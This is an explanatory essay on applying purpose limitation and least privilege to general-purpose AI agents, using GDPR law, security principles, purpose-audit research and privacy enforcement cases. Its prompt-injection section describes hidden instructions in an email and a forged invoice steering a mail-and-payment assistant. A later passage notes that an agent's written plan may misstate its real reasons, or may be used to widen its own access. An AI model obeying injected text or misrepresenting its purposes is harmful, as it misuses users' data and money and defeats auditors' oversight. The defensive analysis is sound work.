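# Can purpose limitation and least privilege constrain general-purpose AI agents?

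## What do purpose limitation and least privilege require, and what is a general-purpose agent?

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law. An organisation that collects personal data (information about an identifiable person) must state why it wants the data and may not later use it in ways incompatible with that purpose. Least privilege is a rule of computer security that every program and user should have only the access needed to complete the job. Both rules are older than the systems regulators and engineers now apply them to. Two computer scientists set out least privilege in 1975, and the European Union's current text on purpose limitation dates from 2016.

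An AI agent is a newer kind of system in which a language model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling tools, which are other software that can search, send, pay or delete. A general-purpose agent gets its tasks from its user at run time, not from a list its maker wrote in advance. This makes it useful, but it also makes purpose limitation and least privilege harder to apply, because they measure access or use against a job or purpose that somebody has already named.

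A user might connect a household assistant of this kind to a bank account and an entire mailbox with twelve years of messages, then ask it to find the plumber's invoice and pay it. The job needs perhaps one email and one payment, but the assistant can access every email and all of the money.

### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the EU's main data protection law. It puts most of its duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing covers nearly anything one can do with data, including reading and storing it. Article 5(1)(b) requires the controller to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it later "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Archiving in the public interest, scientific or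 historical research, and statistics count as compatible if the controller applies the safeguards the law requires.

To meet the duty to specify, an organisation must be clear from the outset about why it collects information, document the reason and inform the people concerned, according to *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The guidance lists avoiding "function creep", the gradual spread of data into unannounced uses, as one benefit.

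New uses are lawful if they are compatible with the old ones. Where neither the person's consent nor a specific law covers the new use, Article 6(4) lists what the controller must take into account:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context in which the controller collected the data, in particular its relationship with the person;
- the nature of the data, and especially whether it concerns such things as health or criminal convictions;
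- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

The list is open-ended and gives no weights. A controller has to make a judgement and be ready to defend it, because Article 5(2) requires controllers to show that they comply.

The European Commission illustrates the test with a bank whose client has a current account and a personal loan. After a year, the bank may use the client's data to check whether the client qualifies for a better loan and a savings scheme, and inform the client, because this reuse is compatible with the original purpose. The bank may not share the data with insurance firms under the same contract without the client's explicit consent, even if the data is identical. The better loan is close to what the client came for and stays within a relationship the client knows about, while the insurers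 are outside that relationship and might use the data to the client's disadvantage.

A new use of personal data can be incompatible with the original purpose even when it is well-intentioned. The ICO gives the example of a family doctor who gives the patient list to a spouse who runs a travel agency, so that patients who need to recuperate can get special holiday deals. This disclosure is incompatible with the reason the doctor held the list. As a rough guide, the ICO says a new purpose is probably incompatible if it is very different from the original one, would surprise people, or would have an unjustified effect on them.

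Every use of personal data, including a compatible reuse, also needs a lawful basis under Article 6(1), such as consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. The ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse* treats compatibility and lawful basis as two separate requirements that an organisation must meet before it reuses personal data. The rules are stricter for data collected with consent, because people consented only to the original use.

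Article 5(1)(c) adds data minimisation, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. What counts as necessary depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to pay one plumber, a single invoice is necessary and the other twelve years of mail are not. If the purpose is to help with whatever the user may want, it is hard to name an email that could never be necessary. A controller that states a vague purpose therefore weakens both purpose limitation and data minimisation.

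The wording of purpose limitation now differs slightly between the UK and the EU. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and Parliament amended it in 2025. Article 5(1)(b) of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) now covers further processing "by or on behalf of a controller", and measures it against the purposes for which that controller collected the data. This wording plainly covers a supplier that runs an agent for a company. The EU is still discussing its own changes. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed a negotiating position, and a note by the Council presidency proposed that scientific research count as a compatible purpose with no further compatibility test. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported a day after the announcement that the package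 was heading into negotiations between the EU institutions. Until those end in a new law, the 2016 text still applies in the EU.

The GDPR exempts people who process data purely for their own household, which may cover someone paying a plumber. The exemption does not extend to companies that provide the means of processing, so the law applies to the firm behind the assistant even where its customer is exempt. The mailbox also contains other people's data, such as the plumber's, a sister's and a doctor's.

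### Least privilege and complete mediation

The security rule, least privilege, comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder on how to keep the users of a shared computer out of one another's files. It is one of eight design principles the paper lists for protection mechanisms, and it states that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A privilege is a permission to do something in the system, such as read a file, change it, or run a program.

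Their main reason was to limit damage. A program that can write to only one file can ruin only that file, whether through a bug or misuse. They also pointed out that when something goes wrong, investigators have fewer programs to audit, because fewer could have caused it. The military "need-to-know" rule applies the same idea to people.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" uses an airline reservation system to show how jobs map to permissions. A reservation agent can make bookings and cancel them for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list, but only for the flights that agent handles. The airline might deliberately withhold the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it has to go to the right level of management. The airline can assign these permissions because it knows what each job involves.

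Least privilege does little if programs can bypass the permission check, so it depends on a second principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They were wary of systems that check once and remember the answer, because the permission may change in the meantime. Under a third principle, fail-safe defaults, a program has no access unless someone has given a reason for it.

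Controllers are legally bound by the GDPR's principles in Article 5, but these principles are only design guidance. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that they were not absolute rules and served best as warnings to take a second look at any design that breaks one.

### The confused deputy

A program can hold a sensible permission, pass every check and still do harm on behalf of someone who had no right to do it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

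Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX and recorded statistics about its own use in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer learned the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX, and gave that name. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

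Complete mediation did not help here, because the operating system did check the access and the compiler's licence allowed it. Least privilege would have helped somewhat. The compiler needed only the statistics file, but its licence covered the whole directory. A narrower licence would have protected the billing records, but, as Hardy noted, a customer could still have named the statistics file and wrecked it.

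Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources". The company gave it its licence and the customer gave it instructions, but it could not mark which of the two authorized a given write. Lists of forbidden file names would not work, because the company kept adding files and some customers had legitimate reasons to use that directory. The staff first added a command that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

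Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the output file. A customer without a ticket for the billing records could not make the compiler write to them. A program that others can trick into using its access for them has been called a confused deputy ever since.

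### How an agent works

Agents add a new sort of deputy that takes its orders in ordinary language. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how to decide what agents may do, describes the basic cycle. The software around the model gives it a description of each available tool. The model produces a structured request, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model and can change what it does next. This request is a tool call, which the review defines broadly as any request through the model that makes a system outside it read, write, compute, send or act on information.

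With the plumber's invoice, the cycle might go like this:

1. The model receives the goal, together with descriptions of tools for searching mail, opening messages and attachments, and making payments.
2. It plans to find the invoice first, and calls the search tool with the words "plumber invoice".
3. The mail software runs the search and returns three messages.
4. The model calls the tool that opens the newest one, and gets back a note with an attached bill for £180.
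5. It opens the attachment, takes the account number and the amount from it, and calls the payment tool.
6. The bank's software confirms the payment, and the model reports to the user that the job is done.

On another day, the search finds nothing because the plumber trades under a company name that the user never mentioned. The agent might then look up the date of the visit in the calendar and search the mail from that week. In another case, the newest message contains only a link to a customer portal, and the agent needs a browser and a password. In a third, the bill was wrong and the plumber sent a corrected one by text message. Each result determines what access the next step needs, so nobody can write the full list before the work starts, and a list based on the case where everything goes smoothly would leave the agent stuck in the others.

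Earlier software agents had less of this trouble. According to Surapani and colleagues, they worked in environments that their designers had modelled explicitly, with a predefined set of actions. Agents built on language models increasingly find and combine tools as they work. One count cited in the review found 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software.

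Instructions have also become looser. A user can tell an agent what should happen without spelling out the procedure in detail, as a programmer has to. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* notes that what a user wants becomes harder to specify fully as agents gain autonomy and work in less predictable surroundings.

Whoever sets up such an assistant must still decide what it can access before the first task arrives. The easy option is a standing permission, which the agent holds all the time. It has to cover the most demanding task anyone might set, so it is far too broad for most tasks, and the agent ends up with access to the whole mailbox and the whole bank account. A task-scoped permission, granted for one task and withdrawn when that task ends, would be much closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, but someone or something would then have to work out what each task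 requires.

### Prompt injection

Wide permissions matter more because an agent may act on instructions that don't come from its user. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. One of the three messages the search returned might come from a stranger and tell any assistant that reads it to forward the last six bank statements to a certain address. The user's request and the stranger's message both reach the model as text, and the model may act on either.

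Surapani and colleagues classify this as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. The stranger can't access the bank account directly, just as the Tymshare customer couldn't access the billing file, but both can act through a program that has access. An agent is harder to protect in one way than Hardy's compiler, which took a single file name from its customers and so had only one input to guard. An agent has to read free text from strangers as part of its work, and an inbox is both what the user wants it to read and a channel through which anyone can send it instructions.

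Least privilege limits what the attacker can gain. If the assistant has no tool for sending mail, the attacker cannot make it email the statements. Least privilege cannot eliminate the risk, because an agent needs some access that an attacker can misuse to do its job. An agent that pays invoices must be able to make payments, and it takes the account number from a document that someone else wrote. A forged invoice could therefore get it to pay an attacker using only the access it needs to pay real invoices.

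### Reach and use

Least privilege limits what an agent can access, while purpose limitation limits how the agent, or the company that runs it, uses what it has accessed. The two are easy to confuse because the same measure often serves both. For example, preventing an assistant from opening the doctor's letters also prevents it from misusing them.

Least privilege limits which data an agent can reach, while purpose limitation governs how the agent uses that data. Software can check access when a tool call arrives and allow or refuse it. Once the agent has data from a mailbox, it can keep using that data in summaries, stored notes and messages to other systems, mostly without another request to the mailbox. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem in 1975 with the example of a person who shows income records to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that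 compiles mailing lists. They called such a restriction putting strings on information, and reported that systems which did it were rare and incomplete.

The ICO nevertheless links data minimisation to least privilege. Under data minimisation, it tells organisations not to give agents access to information just because it might be useful one day, and to develop tools that manage agents' access to personal information. It calls this process "equivalent to the principle of least privilege". The equivalence holds for much of the invoice example, since restricting the assistant to messages from tradespeople would be sound under either rule. An organisation that already practises least privilege also has much of what it needs to apply data minimisation.

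Purpose limitation under the GDPR applies only to personal data. It does not govern whether an agent may read or delete a table of pipe prices, a company's source code or the settings of a pump. Least privilege covers these along with everything else on the machine.

Data minimisation also does little to limit what an agent does in the world. An agent connected to a factory's controls can stop a conveyor belt without reading any personal data. In the milder case of the payment to the plumber, the assistant may read exactly one invoice, as data minimisation requires, and still send £1,800 for a £180 bill. A payment ceiling would have stopped that by limiting the agent's action. The ICO mentions spending limits as something a deployer can set, and lists the actions an agent may take separately from the information it may access.

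The equation also leaves out the misuse of access that the agent rightly has, which purpose limitation exists to prevent. Suppose the assistant opens only the plumber's email and pays the right amount to the right account. The company that runs the assistant then notes from the same email that the household is putting in a new bathroom, and sells that fact to a kitchen showroom. The agent needed the access, and the access could not have been narrower. The mail server's log shows only that the assistant opened one message, just as it would if the company had done nothing but pay the bill.

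## Can anyone tell from an action what purpose it serves?

To enforce an access rule, software checks who is making a request and what they are requesting against what the rule allows. It has all of this information when the request arrives. To enforce a purpose rule, it also needs the reason for the request, which it can't determine from the request itself.

This problem predates AI agents. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) describes a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays with a new technique. The physician sends a patient's record to the practice. HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records, allows this for treatment, but the referral also earns the physician money. The physician would send the same record to the same practice with either motive, so the record and the recipient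 don't show which one it was.

### Purpose labels

Early attempts to make purpose checkable labelled data with the purposes it could be used for. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed databases that store these labels with personal data and require every query to state a purpose. In its example, Alice wants an online bookseller to keep none of her information once her order is complete, so her records carry only the label "purchase". Bob likes getting recommendations, so his records also carry the label "recommendations". A query labelled "recommendations" can return the books Bob bought but not the ones Alice bought.

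The database also lists which staff and programs may use which fields for each purpose. Mallory, a dishonest employee in customer service, labels a query "purchase" and asks for credit card numbers. The database rejects the query because only the program that charges cards may read them. Mallory then tries to steal the email addresses of all registered customers. Customer service regularly needs email addresses to answer questions about orders, so this query passes the access checks.

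The remaining defence is a detector that compares each query with past ones. Customer service might normally look up fewer than 1,000 records a day, all for customers with open orders, so Mallory's query would stand out. But how unusual a query is gives only a rough guide to its purpose. If Mallory copied the addresses of fifty customers with open orders each day, the theft would look like ordinary work.

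The scheme depends on where a query's label comes from. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) has users add it themselves, as in "SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing", but acknowledges that this "requires complete trust on the users". The paper also considers registering each program with a purpose, but this does not work for complex programs that use data for several purposes. A general-purpose agent is an extreme case. Another option is to infer the purpose from the circumstances. For example, someone in the shipping department who looks up an address during business hours is probably shipping something.

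A year later, *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) added a check on the user's claim. It arranges purposes in a tree, with "general purpose" at the top, narrower purposes such as marketing below it, and marketing by email below that. Each piece of data has allowed and prohibited purposes, and prohibitions override permissions. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it, while prohibiting one rules out everything below and above it, because a broader purpose would include the forbidden one. If a customer refuses marketing emails, a request for that customer's data "for marketing" fails, and so does a request for "general purpose".

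The system then compares the stated purpose with the user's role. An administrator could allow the purpose "service update" only for members of the online marketing team who send out service updates, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. This blocks some false claims, but not those that fit the user's job. A team member who looks up a former partner at 3 pm and enters "service update" passes every check, because the system only checks whether the user may claim that purpose.

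Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, in *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, looked instead at the sequence of steps an access belongs to. A nurse who opens a record between admitting a patient and giving a prescribed drug is probably treating that patient. A sequence is better evidence than a single request, but Tschantz and colleagues pointed out that this method left auditors to decide by intuition which sequences serve which purpose.

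### Purpose as planning

Tschantz and colleagues tried to define the link between action and purpose, which the labels had left undefined. On their account, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose, even if the plan fails. A physician who sends an X-ray to a specialist for a diagnosis has sent it for treatment, even if no diagnosis follows. The action also need not be the only way to achieve the purpose, since an MRI scan might have worked as well. But it must contribute something. If the X-ray already showed the problem clearly, sending it is redundant, because the physician could have reached the diagnosis without that step.

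They made this exact with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. It has five parts:

- a finite set of states, which are the situations the planner can be in;
- a finite set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action;
- a reward function, which gives a number for how well an action in a given state serves the goal;
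- a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A strategy picks one action for each state. An optimal strategy has the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. Each purpose has its own reward function, so the same events in a hospital can earn different rewards for treatment and for profit. An action can be for treatment if it belongs to a strategy that is optimal under the reward function for treatment.

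This does not rule out pointless actions at the end. Sending the record after the diagnosis delays no further reward, so it does not lower the total reward in the model, and a strategy that includes it still counts as optimal. Tschantz and colleagues therefore added an action called "stop", and they discard any optimal strategy that continues where another optimal strategy stops.

A survey of 187 people recruited online tested whether this matches what people mean by "purpose". Each person read four versions of a story in which a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with an outside specialist. The hospital's policy allows this only for treating the patient. The versions differed in what the case worker planned and in whether the specialist's treatment worked.

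| Case worker's plan | Treatment | "Obeyed the policy" | "Did not obey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Worked | 97% | 2% |
| Treat the patient | Failed | 95% | 4% |
| Cut the hospital's costs | Worked | 24% | 71% |
| Cut the hospital's costs | Failed | 17% | 79% |

The plan affected respondents' answers far more than the result did. This counts against methods that treat an action as a violation if it fails to advance the purpose. But the questions drew attention to the plan, and Tschantz and colleagues accepted that people might answer differently otherwise. The story also gave respondents a reliable statement of what the case worker was trying to do, which auditors rarely have.

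### What an auditor can work out from a log

The physician's case shows how much an auditor can determine without such a statement. In the model, the physician takes an X-ray, which is clear with probability 0.9. If it is clear, the physician can make a diagnosis immediately. If it is unclear, the physician can send it to the private practice, whose test leads to a diagnosis with probability 0.8. A diagnosis scores 12 for treatment, and every other action scores 0. Tschantz and colleagues don't specify the discount factor, so we assume it is 0.9.

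Suppose the log shows a clear X-ray, then a transfer of the record to the private practice, then a diagnosis. With a clear X-ray, an immediate diagnosis is worth 12. Sending the record first delays the diagnosis by one step, which reduces its value to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. A physician planning only for treatment would have made the diagnosis immediately, so the auditor can conclude that this physician broke the rule. Any other discount factor below 1 would lead to the same conclusion, because the delayed diagnosis would still be worth less than 12.

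Now suppose the X-ray was unclear, and the physician sent it and then made a diagnosis. For treatment, sending is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 and stopping is worth nothing, so sending is the best choice. Sending is also the best choice for profit, if each record sent scores 9 and everything else scores 0. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether the physician was acting for treatment or profit. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability".

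They also state that the physician's whole strategy would be optimal for profit, but this does not follow from their numbers. When the X-ray is clear, sending it earns 9 and diagnosing earns nothing, so a physician who cared only about profit would send every record, and the auditor would catch this whenever the X-ray was clear. Such a physician would also have no reason to diagnose after sending an unclear X-ray. The two motives lead to the same log only when the X-ray is unclear, and only up to the moment of sending. These differences are little help to the auditor, though, because a physician who wants the fees but also wants to keep the job can send only the unclear X-rays, diagnose every patient properly, and leave exactly the log an honest physician would.

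In general, the auditor works out every log that someone pursuing only the allowed purpose could have produced. If the real log is not among them, the claimed purpose is false. Otherwise the claim is only possible, because another purpose might have produced the same log. Tschantz and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to prove compliance this way. They take some comfort that a person who passes the test is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. That is less reassuring for personal data, because the private practice still has the record after the log ends and can use it again.

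The reverse is true of a rule that forbids one purpose, such as "not for marketing". An auditor can confirm that the organisation kept the rule if nobody pursuing marketing could have produced the log. If the log fits a marketing plan, the auditor can't tell from it whether the organisation kept the rule. The GDPR's purpose limitation is closer to a rule that allows only certain purposes. On this analysis, a log of actions can almost never show compliance with such a rule, so a controller that has to demonstrate compliance needs other evidence, such as records of why it built a system and who else receives the data.

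The method also requires the auditor to have both a log of what the person did and a model of everything they could have done. Tschantz and colleagues tried it on a physician with access to a regional database of medical records. The physician can either study general medical literature or read the record of a patient who may never come in. In one case, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a given patient comes next and about a 97% chance that somebody does. Studying helps the physician treat whoever comes, while reading the record helps only with that one patient. Reading it therefore counts as treatment only if it improves that patient's care about 9,700 times as much as studying would (0.97 ÷ 0.0001). Under this test, reading personal data just in case it proves useful is very hard to justify.

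Even this simple model had 1,088 states when the physician could remember two past actions, and an audit took up to 27 seconds on a small laptop. With three remembered actions, the model had 16,250 states and an audit took up to 70 minutes. An assistant with a browser, a bank account and twelve years of mail can face far more situations. The model also assumes perfect planning, so an honest person who makes a poor choice looks like a rule-breaker.

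A year later, in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2013) extended the account from actions to the use of information, which is closer to what data protection law regulates. In their version of the model, the planner cannot see the state directly and has to work from what it has learned.

### Contextual integrity

Another approach focuses less on motives and more on where information goes. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting it comes from, such as medicine, banking or family life. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, describes a flow of information by its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it moves (the "transmission principle"). When someone applies for a mortgage,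 the applicant is the subject, the credit bureau is the sender and the bank is the recipient. The information is a credit report, sent under a waiver the applicant has signed. If the bureau sold the same report to the applicant's landlord, the flow could become wrong because the recipient and the terms would have changed.

The sale of the household's bathroom plans is easy to judge this way, because people who use a service to pay their bills do not expect it to sell facts from their mail to a kitchen showroom. An auditor with a record of the sale does not need to work out what anyone intended.

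Nissenbaum also objects that purpose limitation may restrict very little, because the organisation that collects the data chooses the purpose. She quotes the telecoms company AT&T asking for freedom to describe its uses of data in broad categories such as "for marketing purposes". She argues that the principles built on purpose are "a mere shell" until someone restricts which purposes are acceptable. Under contextual integrity, the standard comes from the norms of the setting, which the collector did not write.

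Someone then has to know what those norms are. Nissenbaum accepts that explicit norms cover only a fraction of the information flows in daily life, and that new technology creates flows nobody had imagined. For these she proposes weighing the interests of those affected, then general values such as fairness, and then the aims of the setting. For example, loose access to medical records defeats the aims of health care if it makes people avoid seeing a doctor. This is a sensible way to argue about a new practice, such as an assistant reading a whole mailbox to pay a plumber, but software could not apply it to each tool call.

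Rules about transferring information can still depend on purpose. HIPAA lets a hospital share a record for treatment, so anyone checking the transfer has to determine what it was for. *Privacy through Accountability* describes a formal logic, informed by contextual integrity, that its developers used to express the entire HIPAA Privacy Rule. Their algorithm can automatically check some conditions, such as those about timing, against an audit log. It returns the conditions about purposes and beliefs for someone to check by other means.

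### Agents that write down their plans

An agent can leave a much fuller record than a physician. The software around it can store the user's request, the available tools, every tool call and its result, and any plan the model wrote. An auditor then knows the stated goal and what else the agent could have tried, but not what would have happened if the agent had tried it.

Some recent work takes the purpose from the user's request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) turns each request into a short-lived certificate, and the agent cannot use a tool, even one it normally has permission for, unless the request justifies the tool's effect. This fixes a weakness in the database schemes, where whoever wanted the data also named the purpose. But the certificate covers only the decision about an action and is, in the paper's words, "not proof that every downstream use of returned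 data" serves the purpose. *Purpose IR* (2026) deals with part of that later use by separating what an agent may look at during a task from what it may keep for reuse. The assistant might have to read the plumber's whole email but keep only the fact that it paid the bill.

An agent's plan is weaker evidence of purpose than the user's request. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that an agent's choice of plan affects which permissions it needs. If a system accepted the plan as proof of purpose, the agent could widen its own access by writing a different plan. Zhou and Zhang also note that context can inform an access decision without itself granting authority. It would be sensible to treat written plans the same way.

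The plan may also not be the real reason for the action, since the same model produces both and nothing guarantees that they match. Suppose the assistant writes "check other recent messages for a bill" while searching for the invoice, then opens a letter from the doctor. It may just be thorough, or it may be obeying a stranger who hid instructions in another email telling it to look for medical details. The written plan fits both explanations, just as the transfer of an unclear X-ray fits both treatment and profit. Opening the letter after paying the bill would be suspicious because the step would be unnecessary, but agents also take unnecessary steps by mistake.

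Auditors can rerun an agent, which they can't do with a physician. They can restore the mailbox, remove the stranger's email and see whether the assistant still opens the doctor's letter. If it almost never does, the email was probably the cause. Auditors need many runs, because a model can act differently on the same input, and they can only test causes they have thought of.

Even a truthful plan may not answer the legal question, because data protection law regulates the controller's purposes, while the plan describes the agent's task. In the bathroom case, the assistant's record would be accurate in every detail, but the evidence of the sale is in the company's contracts and sales records, which an investigator would have to demand from the company.

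## What has enforcement of purpose limits and access limits achieved?

Regulators can demand contracts and internal records that a log of actions does not contain. They have used this power against companies that collected personal data for one purpose and used it for another, and against organisations whose staff could see far more than their jobs required. Most of these cases predate AI agents, but they show how authorities prove each kind of breach, what penalties follow and whether behaviour changes afterwards.

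### Phone numbers given for security

The US has no general federal law on purpose limitation. Its consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that puts data to a new use therefore risks FTC action mainly if it misled people about that use.

From November 2015 to March 2018, Facebook encouraged users to give it their phone numbers for two-factor authentication, which protects an account by sending a code to the owner's phone. Facebook did not make clear that it would also use the numbers for advertising, according to the government's complaint, quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order*. Researchers at Northeastern and Princeton universities exposed the practice in 2018, according to Gizmodo's *FTC to Accuse Facebook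 of Using 2FA Numbers for Ads* (2019). They could detect it from outside the company because Facebook let advertisers upload phone numbers and target ads at their owners.

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, the largest privacy penalty any company had faced, according to the FTC (2019). Little or none of that money was for misusing phone numbers. The Department of Justice (2019), which brought the case on the FTC's behalf, made six allegations. Five were that Facebook had broken a 2012 FTC order, mostly by misleading users about how app developers could get their data. The sixth was the misuse of phone numbers, which the government charged only under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation (Bloomberg Law, *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe*, 2022), so the fine had to be for breaking the 2012 order.

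The Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order* (2019) reports that the FTC counted about 900 million views of Facebook pages carrying allegedly deceptive privacy statements and treated each view as one violation of the 2012 order. The $5 billion settlement came to about $5.56 a view. The legal maximum was $42,530 per violation, or roughly $38 trillion in total, which was not a realistic penalty. FTC staff thought a court would probably not have awarded more than $5 billion, because judges compare penalties with those in earlier cases and the previous record for an FTC case was $168 million. The settlement equaled about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue, which was $55.8 billion.

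Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The settlement bars it from using phone numbers collected for security in its advertising. Facebook must also review the privacy effects of every new product and cut off app developers that fail to justify their need for specific user data. A federal court entered the 20-year order in April 2020, according to the law firm Hunton. In 2023 the FTC proposed tighter terms, alleging that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied. In January 2024 a judge refused to halt that effort while Meta appealed, according to Law360's case page for *United States of America v. Facebook, Inc* (2019).

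Twitter did much the same for longer. From May 2013 to September 2019, it told users it wanted their phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers match these details against their own lists to target particular people. More than 140 million users supplied a number or address between 2014 and 2019, according to the FTC. Twitter disclosed the misuse itself in 2019, as Pixel Envy's *FTC Fines Twitter $150 Million for Using Security Features for Targeted Advertising* notes, and in May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million, about $1.07 per user. The FTC could seek a fine for the phone numbers this time because a 2011 order already prohibited Twitter from misrepresenting how it protected users' private information.

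The settlement banned Twitter from profiting from deceptively collected data and required it to tell users what it had done. It also required Twitter to limit employees' access to personal data, so the settlement imposed both a purpose limit and an access limit.

Another charge came close to purpose limitation as the GDPR defines it. Twitter claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a scheme for moving data from the EU to the US that the EU's highest court struck down in 2020. According to the Department of Justice's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty*, the scheme barred companies from using data in ways "not compatible with the purposes authorized by the users". This charge, too, accused Twitter of lying about following the rule, so it would have failed if Twitter had never claimed to follow it.

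### Reuse under EU law

Under the GDPR, purpose limitation is a duty in itself, so an authority does not have to show that a company misled anyone. In its October 2022 judgment in *Digi* (C-77/21), the EU's Court of Justice examined how far the duty goes.

Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server fault in April 2018. To repair it, the company copied the data of about a third of its residential customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but forgot to delete the copy, which stayed online for almost 18 months until a well-meaning hacker got into the system and told Digi. The hacker could reach the data of some 320,000 people. In May 2020 the Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000, for breaking purpose limitation and storage limitation, the rule that an organisation may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires.

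Digi challenged the fine, and a Budapest court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the two rules. The judges held that a company may copy customer data into a test database if this is compatible with the reason it collected the data, and they indicated that Digi's copying probably was. Customers subscribe to get a working service, and repairing faults helps to provide it, so the copying should not surprise them. Keeping the copy after the tests had ended was unlawful because it no longer served any purpose.

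*Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided in October 2024, concerned a much larger reuse of data. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had first sued Facebook in Vienna ten years earlier. The company collected data about his activity on its own platform and on other websites and apps, and used it to choose advertisements for him. Some were aimed at gay men, although he had not put his sexual orientation on his profile.

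The Court of Justice ruled that data minimisation forbids a social network to use all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type of data. It also ruled that Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation, gathered from third parties, to personalise advertising.

The judges limited how much data a company could use for advertising and for how long, without rejecting advertising as a purpose. This matters for any company that states a broad purpose and treats all the data it holds as relevant. The ruling did not set a number of months or list the permitted types of data, so national courts and authorities must still decide the limits in each case.

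### Staff who could see too much

In November 2014, journalists reported that Uber employees were misusing an internal tool that showed where riders were. Uber replied that it had a strict policy against looking at rider data without a legitimate business reason, and that it monitored access closely. According to the FTC's August 2017 complaint, Uber built software to detect misuse but stopped using it within a year. For about the next six months, it monitored access only to the accounts of certain prominent users, such as its own executives.

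The complaint also described a failure of least privilege. Until 2014, Uber's engineers and programs shared a single key that gave full control over all the data in its cloud storage. An engineer posted the key on a public website, and in May 2014 an intruder used it to reach the names and licence numbers of more than 100,000 drivers. With separate, narrower keys, the same mistake would have exposed much less.

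The FTC had no earlier order against Uber, so it could not fine the company. Instead, Uber agreed to regular outside audits for 20 years. Three months later, the public learned that intruders had broken into the same kind of storage in 2016, again with a key from a code-sharing site, and that Uber had concealed the breach for a year. The FTC then toughened the settlement, which became final in October 2018. The US states, which can seek penalties under their own laws, obtained $148 million over the concealed breach. The FTC later listed that sum among the largest privacy penalties.

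Ring, a maker of home security cameras that Amazon bought in 2018, once let every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine view every customer's videos. In the summer of 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women's cameras, many of them in bedrooms and bathrooms. A colleague reported this, but a supervisor first replied that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts, and took the report seriously only after noticing that the videos were all of attractive women. The number of views did not reveal the misuse because it fitted the job, as it did when Mallory looked up customers with open orders.

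In May 2023 the FTC charged that Ring's broad access to customers' videos was itself an unfair practice. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million in customer refunds, restrict human review of videos, and delete the algorithms it had developed from videos its staff had reviewed unlawfully. Ring could not establish how many other employees had watched videos improperly, because it had not tracked who viewed what.

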